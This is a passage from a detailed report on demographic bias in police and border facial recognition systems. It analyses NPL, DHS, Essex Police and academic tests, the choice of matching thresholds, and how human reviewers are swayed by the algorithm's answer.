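1 − (1 − 0.027)^(19,000,000 / 180,000) ≈ 94%

With the 16.5 million records that POST reports, the estimated false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 92%. At a threshold of 0.85, the test found an FPIR of 0.2%, which would rise to about 19% with 19 million photos.

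The 94% is probably too high, because the calculation gives everyone the same 2.7% risk. Applying the formula to each group's own rate gives practically 100% for Black women, 35% for Black men and 10% for White women. The average over six groups of equal size is a little over half. Differences between individuals within each group would lower it further.

The make-up of the database also matters. If Black women accounted for 1% of its photos, as they do of arrests, it would hold 190,000 photos of them, only about six times as many as the test. If Black women are confused only with one another, about half of the searches for Black women who are not in the database would then return someone, instead of nearly all. White men would have more than 400 times as many potential lookalikes as in the test, so their rate could rise a lot from near zero, but the test produced too few errors for White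 men to estimate how much.

NPL did not make this projection. In its tests of live systems, it only scales results down to smaller watchlists than it tested, which is safer because errors are then rare. The international standard requires checking an upward projection against real searches. Until someone does that, the sensible conclusion is that the FPIR in the national database is far above 2.7% at this threshold, by an unknown amount.

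### The other three products

NPL tested NEC's and Corsight's software on video from live deployments. Each subject walked past the cameras about ten times, roughly 4,000 walks in total, and the software compared their faces with the custody photos. The table shows selected thresholds, which are not comparable between vendors.

| Product | Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | People with a false positive | Differences in FPIR between groups |
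|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC NeoFace V4, live | 0.60 | 89% | 0.30% | 7 | Not significant |
| NEC NeoFace V4, live | 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 33 | Significant |
| Idemia, still images | 3500 | 100% | 0% | 0 | None |
| Idemia, still images | 2010 | 100% | 5.0% | – | Significant for age only |
| Corsight Apollo 4, live | 63 | 83% | 0% | 0 | None |
| Corsight Apollo 4, live | 55 | 89% | 0.17% | 3 | Not significant |
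| Corsight Apollo 4, live | 50 | 92% | 0.52% | 10 | Significant |

The Home Office's figure of one false alert per 6,000 faces, which the government quotes for the whole country, is based on twelve false alerts in the NEC test. Seven people triggered them in about 4,000 walks, at a threshold of 0.60 and with a watchlist of 178,000. Mansfield divided that rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 10,000.

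He also tested NEC's software on still images, where it ranked the right person first in every search. He called this equitable, but the result covered only searches for people who were in the database. By that standard, Cognitec's software would have been nearly perfect too. Its bias became visible only when NPL measured false positives in searches for people who were not in the database.

The Home Office has chosen Idemia's algorithm for a new national service. In NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the lowest score for a correct match was 3981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3051, so any threshold between those scores would have separated all the correct matches from the wrong ones.

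The comparison at lower thresholds is better evidence of progress than the perfect score, because there are errors to compare. When Idemia's overall FPIR was 2.0%, the rate was 2.4% for Black subjects and 1.5% for White subjects. When Cognitec's overall FPIR was 2.7%, the rate was 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for White subjects. Idemia's false positives are spread more evenly, even at settings that produce many of them.

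Only Corsight's software received a verdict of "not equitable". The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises keeping the FPIR of live systems below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports an estimated FPIR of 1 in 1,900 overall but about 1 in 375 for Black women, at a threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate for Black women met the guideline and NPL judged the same threshold equitable.

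The police's own account is less complete. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* lists the three thresholds at which NPL considered equitability but reports findings for only two, 55 and 63, where the differences were not significant.

### "Not significant" in a sample of 401 people

NPL calls a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the groups' true rates are equal. A difference that fails this test may still be real.

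At a threshold of 50, Corsight's software had a false positive rate of 1.71% for Black subjects, 0.20% for Asian subjects and zero for White subjects, and the differences were statistically significant. At 55, the rates were 0.54%, 0.10% and zero, and the differences were no longer significant. Only three people had false alerts at the higher threshold, which is too few to establish any pattern. NPL acknowledges this, yet still counts the software as equitable at 55.

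The published rates also show that the errors were concentrated. One Black woman accounted for five of the seven false alerts at 55, on about half of her walks. In a similar case, NEC's software matched one person to five different strangers, and Mansfield could not identify a reason. If a system works well for almost everyone in a group but badly for one or two people, the result depends heavily on whether the volunteers include one of them.

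In some cases, whether a difference counts as statistically significant depends on the choice of test. At a threshold of 2010, Idemia's software had an FPIR of 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men. NPL compared all six groups of sex and ethnicity at once and got a p-value, the probability of differences this large by chance, of 0.068, just above the cut-off of 0.05. For Cognitec's software, NPL had compared Black women directly with Black men. The same comparison for Idemia, calculated from the published rates and standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.03. Comparing all groups first is a reasonable precaution against chance findings, but a result of "no significant difference" is then weaker reassurance, because a direct comparison of two groups may still find one.

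In the NEC test, all seven people with false alerts at a threshold of 0.60 were aged 21 to 30, a group that made up about a quarter of the walks. If age made no difference, seven people would all fall into the same quarter only about once in 4,000 times. This is hard to reconcile with Mansfield's conclusion that no demographic imbalance was significant at that threshold, though anyone who looks for patterns afterwards will find some. The three people with false alerts in the Corsight test were also in their twenties. The tests share their subjects, so these may be some of the same people, and agreement between the four tests is weaker evidence than agreement between four separate samples would be.

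NPL's rules make this problem worse. In the first three tests, a system counted as equitable if the differences were absent, statistically insignificant or of no practical consequence. For Corsight, NPL required only that any statistically significant difference be of no practical consequence. Under both versions, a system can pass because the test was too small to detect a difference.

A result of zero false positives has the same weakness. Idemia had no false positives, but by the rule of three its true FPIR could still be as high as 0.08% counted by searches or 0.75% counted by people, the same limits as for Cognitec's result at 0.90. Scaled up to 19 million photos, those limits become about 8% and 55%.

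The scores are more encouraging, because Idemia's FPIR roughly halved with every 150 points added to the threshold. If that trend continues, the rate at 3500 would be about 0.005% in the test database and 0.5% with 19 million photos. NIST found that the FPIR of an earlier Idemia search algorithm hardly rose with the size of the database, so the rate with 19 million photos could be lower than 0.5%. But twins, siblings and people with records under two names could produce more high scores in a national database than the trend predicts.

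The same rule cannot settle whether Corsight at 63 meets the 1 in 1,000 guideline for Black women. With a watchlist of 18,000, the upper limit on their FPIR is about 1 in 2,000 if each of their roughly 600 walks counts as a trial, but about 1 in 200 if each of the 60 women counts as one.

Public statements can leave out these qualifications. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test accurately says that at some settings the algorithm shows "no significant demographic variation in performance". But in a statement quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the department said that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", without mentioning the settings. NPL found significant differences outside the best range. At a very strict threshold, for example, Idemia's software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7%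 of Black men.

### Conditions the tests left out

The still photos were good, with large, fully visible faces, and staff usually retook a picture if it was blurred or the person's eyes were shut. Police probe images often come from CCTV, doorbell cameras or social media. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some users had submitted blurred images or ones with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Mansfield warned in 2023 that performance might be worse on poorer images, and suggested testing this by degrading the existing photos in a controlled way.

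NPL also took each person's probe and reference photos within a day or two of each other, whereas a custody photo may be years old. The hit rates are therefore probably higher than police would get in practice. The tests could not show whether ageing affects some groups more than others.

Conditions on the street made as much difference to hit rates as demographics did. The NEC software recognised 83% of subjects on its worst day and 94% on its best. On the most crowded day it recognised 77% of people shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller people, probably because others blocked the camera's view of shorter people. Most of the police cadets came on that day, so part of the apparent effect of age was due to height and crowding.

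The three ethnic categories are broad. "Asian" combines people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese heritage, and "Black" combines African and Caribbean heritage. NIST found large differences within such categories, and especially high false match rates for Somalis. The 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity are too few to analyse, and the custody photos included no one from those groups.

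NPL's tests did not include human reviewers, although the Home Office relies on manual checks to protect the public from the algorithm's bias. Reviewers may well catch most false matches, but NPL's figures don't measure how many they catch, or whether they catch them equally often for every group.

### Tested, deployed and current versions

NPL tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software because the Police National Database uses it. Cognitec released that version in 2020 and was on version 5.9 when the results came out in December 2025. According to an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers had first learned of the bias more than a year earlier. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec says its upgrades since 5.5 have improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias". It has also replaced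 the component that finds faces in an image.

NIST's data also suggest that Cognitec's algorithms have improved. The false match rate for the worst group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 version to 0.5% with one that Cognitec submitted in 2024. But Cognitec says the 2024 algorithm falls somewhere between those in versions 5.5 and 5.9, so the lower rate applies to neither the software the police use nor the upgrade they could have bought. It also comes from one-to-one checks. NPL's results show that the deployed version is biased, but not how much of that bias an upgrade would have removed.

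An upgrade can also improve accuracy without eliminating demographic differences in error. The police last updated the search algorithm in 2021. Liberty Investigates reports that Home Office tests the following year found it returned seven times as many correct matches, but also produced more false positives for women than for men and performed differently across racial groups.

NPL tested Idemia's algorithm before, rather than after, the police began to use it. In March 2026 an MP asked when forces would get it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). The Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on NPL's results and other evidence and will monitor the service in use, and that the police may later consider changing the settings nationally. NPL's evidence supports a threshold of 3500. If the police lowered it to 2010 to get more leads, about one in twenty of the test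 searches for people not in the database would return a stranger.

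## Tests with volunteers in staged checkpoints and on the street

A threshold matters only once a camera has produced a usable photo. Tests on stored photos start with images that are already usable. At an airport or on a street, people look at their phones, wear hats or walk past before the camera has a clear view, and the lighting may suit some faces better than others. A scenario test, with volunteers and a working system, includes these conditions.

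Such a test can also separate causes of error that are mixed together in stored photos. Sirotin (2021), who works at the US government's test facility in Maryland, gives height as an example. If a system recognises short people less often, its algorithm may handle their faces badly, or its camera may take worse pictures of them. A tester can find out which is responsible by changing the camera and keeping the algorithm the same.

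### The Maryland rallies

In March 2018 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs US border and airport security, held its first Biometric Technology Rally at the Maryland Test Facility, an affiliated laboratory. The rally tested commercial products at a staged security checkpoint, where each system had to photograph and identify volunteers within a realistic time limit. Biometric Update's *DHS ‘very pleased’ with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D* reports 364 volunteers and 4,368 assessments, or 12 per person.

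The testers separate two kinds of failure. Either the camera takes no usable photo, or it takes one and the software doesn't link it to the right person. Multiplying the two success rates gives the share of people for whom the whole system works. If a camera captures 93% of people and the algorithm matches 99% of those, the system works for about 92%, and a perfect algorithm would raise that only to 93%.

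Capture failures were common in 2018. In the rally data behind *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), each of the 11 face systems failed to capture at least one of the 333 volunteers. Together the systems produced 3,324 photos, about 9% fewer than the 3,663 expected if each had photographed every volunteer once.

Defense Daily's *Latest Tech Rally Shows Improvements In Face Recognition Systems* covers a later rally. The lead testing official said that vendors had become better at identifying people with partly covered faces, regardless of demographics, but that the cameras still needed more work. In another rally, volunteers went through in groups of two to four. Defense Daily's *DHS Testing Shows Effectiveness Of Facial Capture, Recognition With Small Groups* reports that the best combination of camera and algorithm identified more than 97%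 of them, in under two seconds each. An agency that buys a different combination can't assume it will do as well.

### Skin tone and the camera

The best evidence on how cameras affect demographic gaps comes from the first rally. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), Cook, Howard and colleagues ran the photos from 11 systems through a single matching algorithm, so any difference between the systems came from how they took the photos. The researchers then used a linear model to estimate the effect of each personal characteristic while holding the others constant.

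Volunteers with darker skin took longer to get through the checkpoint, and their photos received lower similarity scores when the software compared them with other photos of the same person. Skin reflectance, the share of light that skin reflects, had a stronger overall effect than sex, age, height or eyewear. It also predicted performance better than the volunteers' self-reported race.

The effect of skin tone depended on the camera and almost disappeared with the most accurate system. In an illustration by Sirotin, two example scores are 0.802 and 0.658 with one camera, and 0.930 and 0.882 with another. At a threshold of 0.7, only the first camera would have caused a missed match. This supports NIST's view that misses depend heavily on the photo. It doesn't explain the gaps in false matches, which NIST also found in good portraits.

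Men scored higher than women, but only when the software compared photos taken on different days. Hair and make-up may explain the gap. A test using photos taken on the same day would miss it, and NPL's tests of the British systems may have understated it because they used photos taken within a day or two of each other.

In May 2019 the facility photographed 345 volunteers with nine devices and measured their skin with a calibrated instrument. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) compares those measurements with the skin tone in the photos. Sirotin (2022), summarizing the group's work, concluded that commercial systems do not reproduce skin tone reliably. Only about 60% of the images in a photo collection called MEDS-II had skin colours within the natural range. Researchers who judge skin tone from such photos will therefore put some people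 in the wrong group.

### The department's own figures

A DHS directive of September 2023 required tests of all the department's face recognition. In January 2025 the department published results for eight of its 14 uses, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition*. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that more than 1,600 volunteers took part in the tests of airport systems. The main system, CAT-2, compares a traveller's face with the photo on their identity document. It took an average of 23 seconds per person, and face capture and matching each worked more than 99% of the time.

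The table combines figures by group from Nextgov and MeriTalk.

| System | Step | Lower success rate | Higher success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-2 airport identity check | Matching | 98%, Black volunteers | Over 99%, White volunteers |
| Border checks | Matching | 98%, darker skin | Over 99%, lighter skin |
| Global Entry touchless portals | Matching | 97%, ages 18 to 30 | Over 99%, other ages |
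| PreCheck Touchless (pilot) | Detecting a face | 88%, lowest group | 97%, highest group |

For CAT-2, the department reported no significant variation by age, gender, race or skin tone. But it had designed the test to detect only differences of 5% or more (Petersen, 2025, *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*). A 2% failure rate for Black volunteers and a rate below 1% for White volunteers differ by less than that, although the first is more than twice the second. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 1% would require about 2,300 people in each group, more than the whole test had.

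The success rates do not measure how often an impostor would get through, the error for which NIST found the largest demographic gaps. A volunteer test can hardly measure that by group. If 200 of the volunteers were Black women, comparing every pair of them would give 19,900 comparisons, and at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 the testers would expect 0.2 errors.

The most useful result concerns PreCheck Touchless, a system for passengers enrolled in the fast-track security programme. Matching worked more than 99% of the time once the system had a photo, but the system captured a photo only 93% of the time, and less often for people with darker skin. The department traced this to the face detector, which checks that the picture contains a face before the software tries to recognise it, and added manual capture as a remedy.

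*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (2025), by Cook, Cuffney and four others in the Maryland group, describes the same kind of fault. A company can buy an excellent matching algorithm but use it with a free face detector that rejects some groups more often. NIST's test would not reveal the problem because it covers only the matching algorithm.

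The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) called the Maryland approach a promising model for testing. Its future is less certain, since the department removed the directive from its website in February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* (2025). Records from real checkpoints are a poor substitute for these tests because the airport systems normally delete each photo after a match.

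### A street test in Essex

Maryland results have also influenced British police. Detective Superintendent Jennings (2026) reports in *Equality impact assessment* that when Essex Police bought Corsight's live facial recognition, the supplier cited the software's performance at the September 2022 rally. Two later tests of Corsight's software gave much lower hit rates.

| Test | Setting | Threshold | People correctly identified |
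|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland rally, 2022 | Staged checkpoint, usable photos only | – | 99.8% |
| NPL, published 2026 | Recorded street footage from 2022 | 55 | 89% |
| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Essex Police's cameras in Chelmsford | 55 | 50.7% |

The rally figure is a matching rate, so it leaves out people the camera failed to capture. Corsight may also have changed the software since then. The other two tests used the same product at the same threshold, yet in Chelmsford the system missed about half the people it should have found.

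Essex Police commissioned the Cambridge test, which took place in February 2025. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans during a live deployment. The system recognised men more often than women, and Black people significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups. According to Jennings, if 100 Black and 100 White people on the watchlist had passed the camera, the system would have identified about ten more Black people than White people.

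Cook and colleagues found the reverse in Maryland, where people with darker skin got lower scores. This result also differs from NPL's result for the Police National Database software, which missed Black men most often at a strict threshold. But it agrees with NPL's test of the Corsight software itself, for which Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives hit rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for White men. Which group a system misses more often therefore depends on the product and the conditions, and a police force cannot infer it from tests of other systems.

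Press coverage and the police contrasted the two Corsight studies because the difference was statistically significant in the Cambridge study but not in NPL's. The gaps were of similar size, about ten percentage points and eight. One fell just inside the cut-off for significance and the other just outside it, so the findings hardly contradict each other. The Cambridge sample was also smaller than its 2,251 observations suggest, because they came from only 188 actors, about 12 each. If everyone walked past equally often, only about 45 of the actors were Black.

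The Cambridge researchers recorded only six false positives, four of them involving Black people, who made up 23.8% of the observations. If errors fell on people at random, four or more out of six would involve Black people about 3% of the time. According to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, the researchers called the imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but only suggestive. The 3% figure holds only if the errors are independent. In NPL's test, one woman caused most of the false alerts, and if one actor did the same here, the evidence is even weaker.

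The differences in both error rates may have a common cause. If the software gives higher scores to Black faces in general, a single threshold will produce more correct alerts for Black people on the watchlist and more false alerts for those not on it. The available results fit this explanation but do not prove it. If it is correct, calling the software "more accurate for Black people" is misleading, because the higher scores that raise the hit rate also produce more false alerts.

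A higher hit rate for one group can itself be unfair. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, pointed out that a Black offender passing the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified than other offenders. The cameras would then miss more White offenders, even if every alert were correct.

### The pause and the changes

Essex Police last deployed the system on 26 August 2025, but the pause became widely known only in March 2026, when the data protection regulator published an audit. The force has given two reasons for the pause. According to Jennings, officers stopped after three false alerts in nine days, and he also lists a pause among the responses to the Cambridge study. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) mentions only the study.

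The three false alerts had different causes. The first involved a tiny watchlist image that the system should have rejected. The second scored 55.19, just above the threshold. The third involved a side view of a missing child and scored 75.46, so raising the threshold to 60 or 65 would not have prevented it.

Corsight and Essex Police then changed the settings. A passing face must now be at least 60 pixels wide, up from 50, before the software tries to recognise it, and a face on the watchlist must be at least 100 pixels wide. These changes may reduce false alerts, but they could also increase misses among people far from the camera. Corsight said it had also altered the algorithm to reduce the disparity in hit rates. Essex Police cites only Corsight's statement as evidence of that improvement, and the published hit rates do not necessarily apply to the altered version.

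The force kept the threshold at 55. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, had advised against raising it because the system would miss more offenders. He also calculated from NPL's results that lowering it to 51 would add 1.7% to identifications and 0.23% to false alarms, and thought this was not necessarily worthwhile. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the county's data ethics committee told the force not to ignore either study and suggested asking both research teams why their results differed. That was good advice, because a fall in the hit rate from 89% to 51% affects the system's usefulness more than moving the threshold between 51 and 55.

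Essex Police had already seen signs of the low hit rate. In October 2024, a deployment in Southend produced four correct alerts and one false one. When staff replayed the footage at a threshold of 40, the software flagged four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist. If those identifications were right, the live system had missed at least half the wanted people who passed. Staff could not confirm them, and the numbers are tiny. Still, replaying recorded footage is a cheap way for any force to look for misses.

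In its May 2026 statement, Essex Police overstated the results by saying that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. The Cambridge researchers had flagged the four false positives among Black people, and NPL had found a significant difference at a threshold of 50. The force can fairly say that false alerts were rare at 55 and that neither team proved a gap at that threshold.

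### People who see the algorithm's answer

Agencies rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. This works best when people judge the faces independently, but experiments suggest that they don't.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some did this without help, while others first saw a label saying that a computer or another person had already decided whether the faces matched. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the response scale, and the effect was the same whether the supposed source was a person or a computer.

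Seeing a label changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before they called two faces a match, but it did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. The word "match" lowered their threshold, so they became more likely to accept both true and false matches. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment in which the algorithm's influence grew when masks covered part of the faces.

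Telling people to ignore the algorithm may not help. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment with a fictitious algorithm that gave the right answer for 60% of pairs, the wrong answer for 20% and no answer for the rest. Participants were less accurate when its answer was wrong, even when the researchers had told them to ignore it. As the title indicates, people also rely on the algorithm more under time pressure, and officers watching live alerts normally work under time pressure.

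Human review may still be useful despite the results of these experiments. The participants were volunteers judging photos on a screen, and trained police reviewers may do better. Some researchers have also found that people match faces more accurately with an algorithm's help than without it.

Even good reviewers would not necessarily make the errors more equal. For the Police National Database software at a threshold of 0.80, NPL measured false positive rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. If reviewers rejected nine out of ten wrong candidates in both groups, the rates would fall to about 1% and 0.04%, but the rate for Black women would still be about 25 times the rate for Black men. To narrow that ratio, reviewers would have to catch a larger share of the false matches for Black women than for Black men. An agency has to test the reviewers together with the software to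 find out whether they do.

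## Studies by academics and campaigners without official access

Academics and campaigners can rarely test a police system, let alone the software and its reviewers together. Instead, they test commercial products on publicly available photos. These tests still produced the two best-known results in the field and much of what researchers know about why error rates differ between groups.

### Guessing a person's sex from a portrait

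*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped the three lighter types together and the three darker types together. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through publicly available services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows how often each product got the person's sex wrong.

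| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

These gaps were not visible in overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. The benchmark included only about 270 darker-skinned women, but even the best product misclassified more than 50 of them. Errors were so common that a small team could establish a difference, which NPL often could not do with 401 people and much rarer errors.

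The African portraits were on average less sharp than the European ones, so photo quality might have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistently good. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%, and no other group's exceeded 6%. This is a good check, although it included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) provides another check, also reporting the lowest accuracy for African American women in tests of Amazon and Microsoft products on police mugshots.

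Skin colour itself may not be the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that it might correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a later analysis by Muthukumar, who concluded that skin type had minimal effect on the software's decisions.

These tests measure how well software guesses a person's sex, not how well it recognises faces. When a follow-up study added Amazon's product in January 2019, the company objected in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the two functions are separate and use different training data. That is correct, and software could get a woman's sex wrong in every photo and still recognise her each time.

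Gender Shades mattered because it showed that outsiders could find a large fault without the vendor's help, and that testers need to look at combinations of characteristics. In NPL's test of the Police National Database software, for example, the overall false positive rate for Black subjects hid a large gap between Black women and Black men. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) go further in *Outsider Oversight*, saying that NIST failed to measure demographic differences in its regular vendor tests until after Gender Shades. This is too harsh, because NIST had been giving developers such data since 2017, though it did not publish its main public report until 2019.

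### The test on members of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US campaign group, tested face recognition itself. For $12.33, the group used Amazon's Rekognition software to build a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and search it for every member of the House and Senate (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). At the default settings, the software matched 28 of the 535 members to someone else's arrest photo.

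That is a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 5.2%. If the comparisons were independent, the false match rate was only about 1 in 465,000, so the result mostly shows how errors accumulate in a database search.

People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but 11 of the 28 false matches. About 10% of them were falsely matched, compared with 4% of White members. If false matches were distributed at random among members, a share this large would occur less than 2% of the time. Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid Case for Not Giving Its Face Recognition Tech* reported an error rate of 39% for non-white members, but 39% is their share of the false matches.

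Amazon's main objection was that the ACLU had used a similarity threshold of 80%. A spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) said the company guided police to use at least 95%. A day later Wood (2018), who ran Amazon's machine learning business, put the figure at 99% in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match*. Wood also reported repeating the test at 99% with a database 30 times as large and getting no misidentifications. At the ACLU's threshold, a database of that size would have wrongly matched roughly 80% of the politicians, so the threshold greatly affects the error rate. The ACLU's result cannot show how the software performs at 99%.

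But Amazon did not say how many correct matches its software would lose at 99%, and its objection does not describe police practice well. The 80% setting was Amazon's default. A 2017 blog post that Amazon wrote with the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used 85% (ACLU, 2018). In early 2019 the office, then the only police client Amazon acknowledged, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold. One of the office's slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have discarded.

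The sheriff's system returned the five closest faces, however low their scores, according to *About-Face*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight. The ACLU used a stricter setting in its test, and 507 of its 535 searches returned nobody. The sheriff's configuration would have returned five strangers for every search. The office said that it treated the results only as leads and barred investigators from acting on them alone, which makes the quality of human review decisive. But deputies did not see the scores, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by Business Insider.

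Wood also objected that the arrest photos might have skewed the results. This objection is stronger against the racial comparison. If Black people were overrepresented in the database, Black politicians had more potential lookalikes in it, and the ACLU did not separate this effect from the algorithm's. NPL later balanced its database for this reason. The distinction matters less for someone exposed to a police search, because a real arrest database may be skewed in the same way.

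### Why one threshold gives unequal errors

A single threshold can treat two groups differently even if the software tells people apart equally well in both. Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, using 53,231 mugshots from MORPH, a collection available to researchers. The team, from the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame, tested two commercial products and two open neural networks. For each, they plotted the scores for pairs of different people (the impostor distribution) and pairs of photos of the same person (the genuine distribution).

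With all four programs, African Americans had higher scores than White people, both when the two photos showed the same person and when they showed different people. At a shared threshold, African Americans therefore had more false matches and generally fewer misses. There were signs of the same pattern in the Essex results. Comparing miss rates at equal false match rates hides the pattern, because each group then has a different threshold. By that method, two of the four programs looked better for White people and two for African Americans.

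Researchers summarise how well a program separates the two distributions with a statistic called d-prime:

d′ = (μ_G − μ_I) / √((σ_G² + σ_I²) / 2)

Here μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and G and I mean genuine and impostor. For one of the networks, d-prime was 6.69 for African Americans and 6.59 for White people. The network told African Americans apart at least as well, but a shared threshold was too low for their range of scores. D-prime describes the bulk of the scores, while false matches come from the extreme tail. Equal d-prime values therefore do not guarantee equal error rates, even with separate thresholds.

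*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) found that women had higher impostor scores (for photos of different people) than men but lower genuine scores (for photos of the same person) in White, African American and Asian groups. Women get more false matches and more false non-matches because their two score distributions are closer together.

In an invented example, all scores have a standard deviation of 1. Group B's scores are half a point higher than group A's throughout, while group C's two distributions are closer together than those of A or B.

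| Group | Mean, different people | Mean, same person | Threshold | False match rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.13% |
| B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 1 in 4,300 | 0.02% |
| B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.13% |
| C | 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 1 in 4,300 | 0.62% |
| C | 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 2.3% |

A half-point shift makes false matches seven times as common. Raising the shared threshold to 5 would make them far rarer in every group, but group B's rate would then be 12 times group A's. An agency that raises its threshold can therefore reduce everyone's risk of a false match and still report a worse ratio between groups.

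### What separate thresholds would do and cost

A separate threshold of 4.5 for group B removes the whole disparity, but a separate threshold for group C equalizes false matches while raising misses to about 17 times group A's rate. The Police National Database software shows a similar trade-off. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 for Black women alone would have eliminated their false positives in NPL's test, but the software would have missed one in ten of the Black women who were in the database.

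Separate thresholds also require sorting people into groups. At a border, the passport at least gives a sex and a nationality, but a police probe image shows an unknown person, so an officer or a classifier would have to guess. The classifiers in *Gender Shades* got the sex of up to a third of darker-skinned women wrong, and such mistakes could result in the wrong threshold for the people the policy was meant to protect.

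Setting a threshold for each broad racial category wouldn't solve the problem either. In the NIST study, Imperial's algorithm confused Somali men with each other about 14 times as often as Nigerian men, so a single threshold for Black men would leave a large gap in error rates among them. An agency would also have to defend counting the same score as a match for one race and not for another. A shared threshold strict enough for the worst-affected group is more practical, provided the agency accepts more missed matches for everybody.

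### Photos, hair and training data

Krishnapriya and colleagues checked whether worse photos explained the racial difference. Software that applies the international standard for passport photos accepted 57% of the White mugshots and 48% of the African American ones, apparently mostly because of brightness. Using only the accepted photos improved accuracy, mainly by removing very low scores between photos of the same person. Photo quality did not explain why African Americans had higher scores between photos of different people. Better photography would therefore reduce misses more than false matches, as NIST also found.

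The choice of software can reverse a demographic gap in false match rates. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), the open algorithm ArcFace had a false match rate for African American men 3.9 times that for White men, but a commercial product's rate was 65% lower for African American men than for White men. African American women had a higher rate than White men with both programs, 34 times as high with ArcFace and 2.7 times as high with the commercial product. Black men's faces therefore do not inevitably produce a higher false match rate, and even for Black women most of the gap depended on the program.

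*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) attributes lower accuracy on women's faces to hairstyles, make-up and the shape of the face. A program trained on a gender-balanced dataset still missed women more often than men in all three of the paper's photo collections.

Training on equal numbers of faces from each racial group is neither necessary for equal separation nor enough to ensure it. The network with nearly equal d-prime values was trained on a collection with an estimated five or six White people for every African American. The Federation of American Scientists describes a collection with equal numbers of White, Indian, Asian and African faces in which the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. Training data clearly matter, though, since algorithms from East Asia tend to do better on East Asian faces.

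### Poor images and human reviewers

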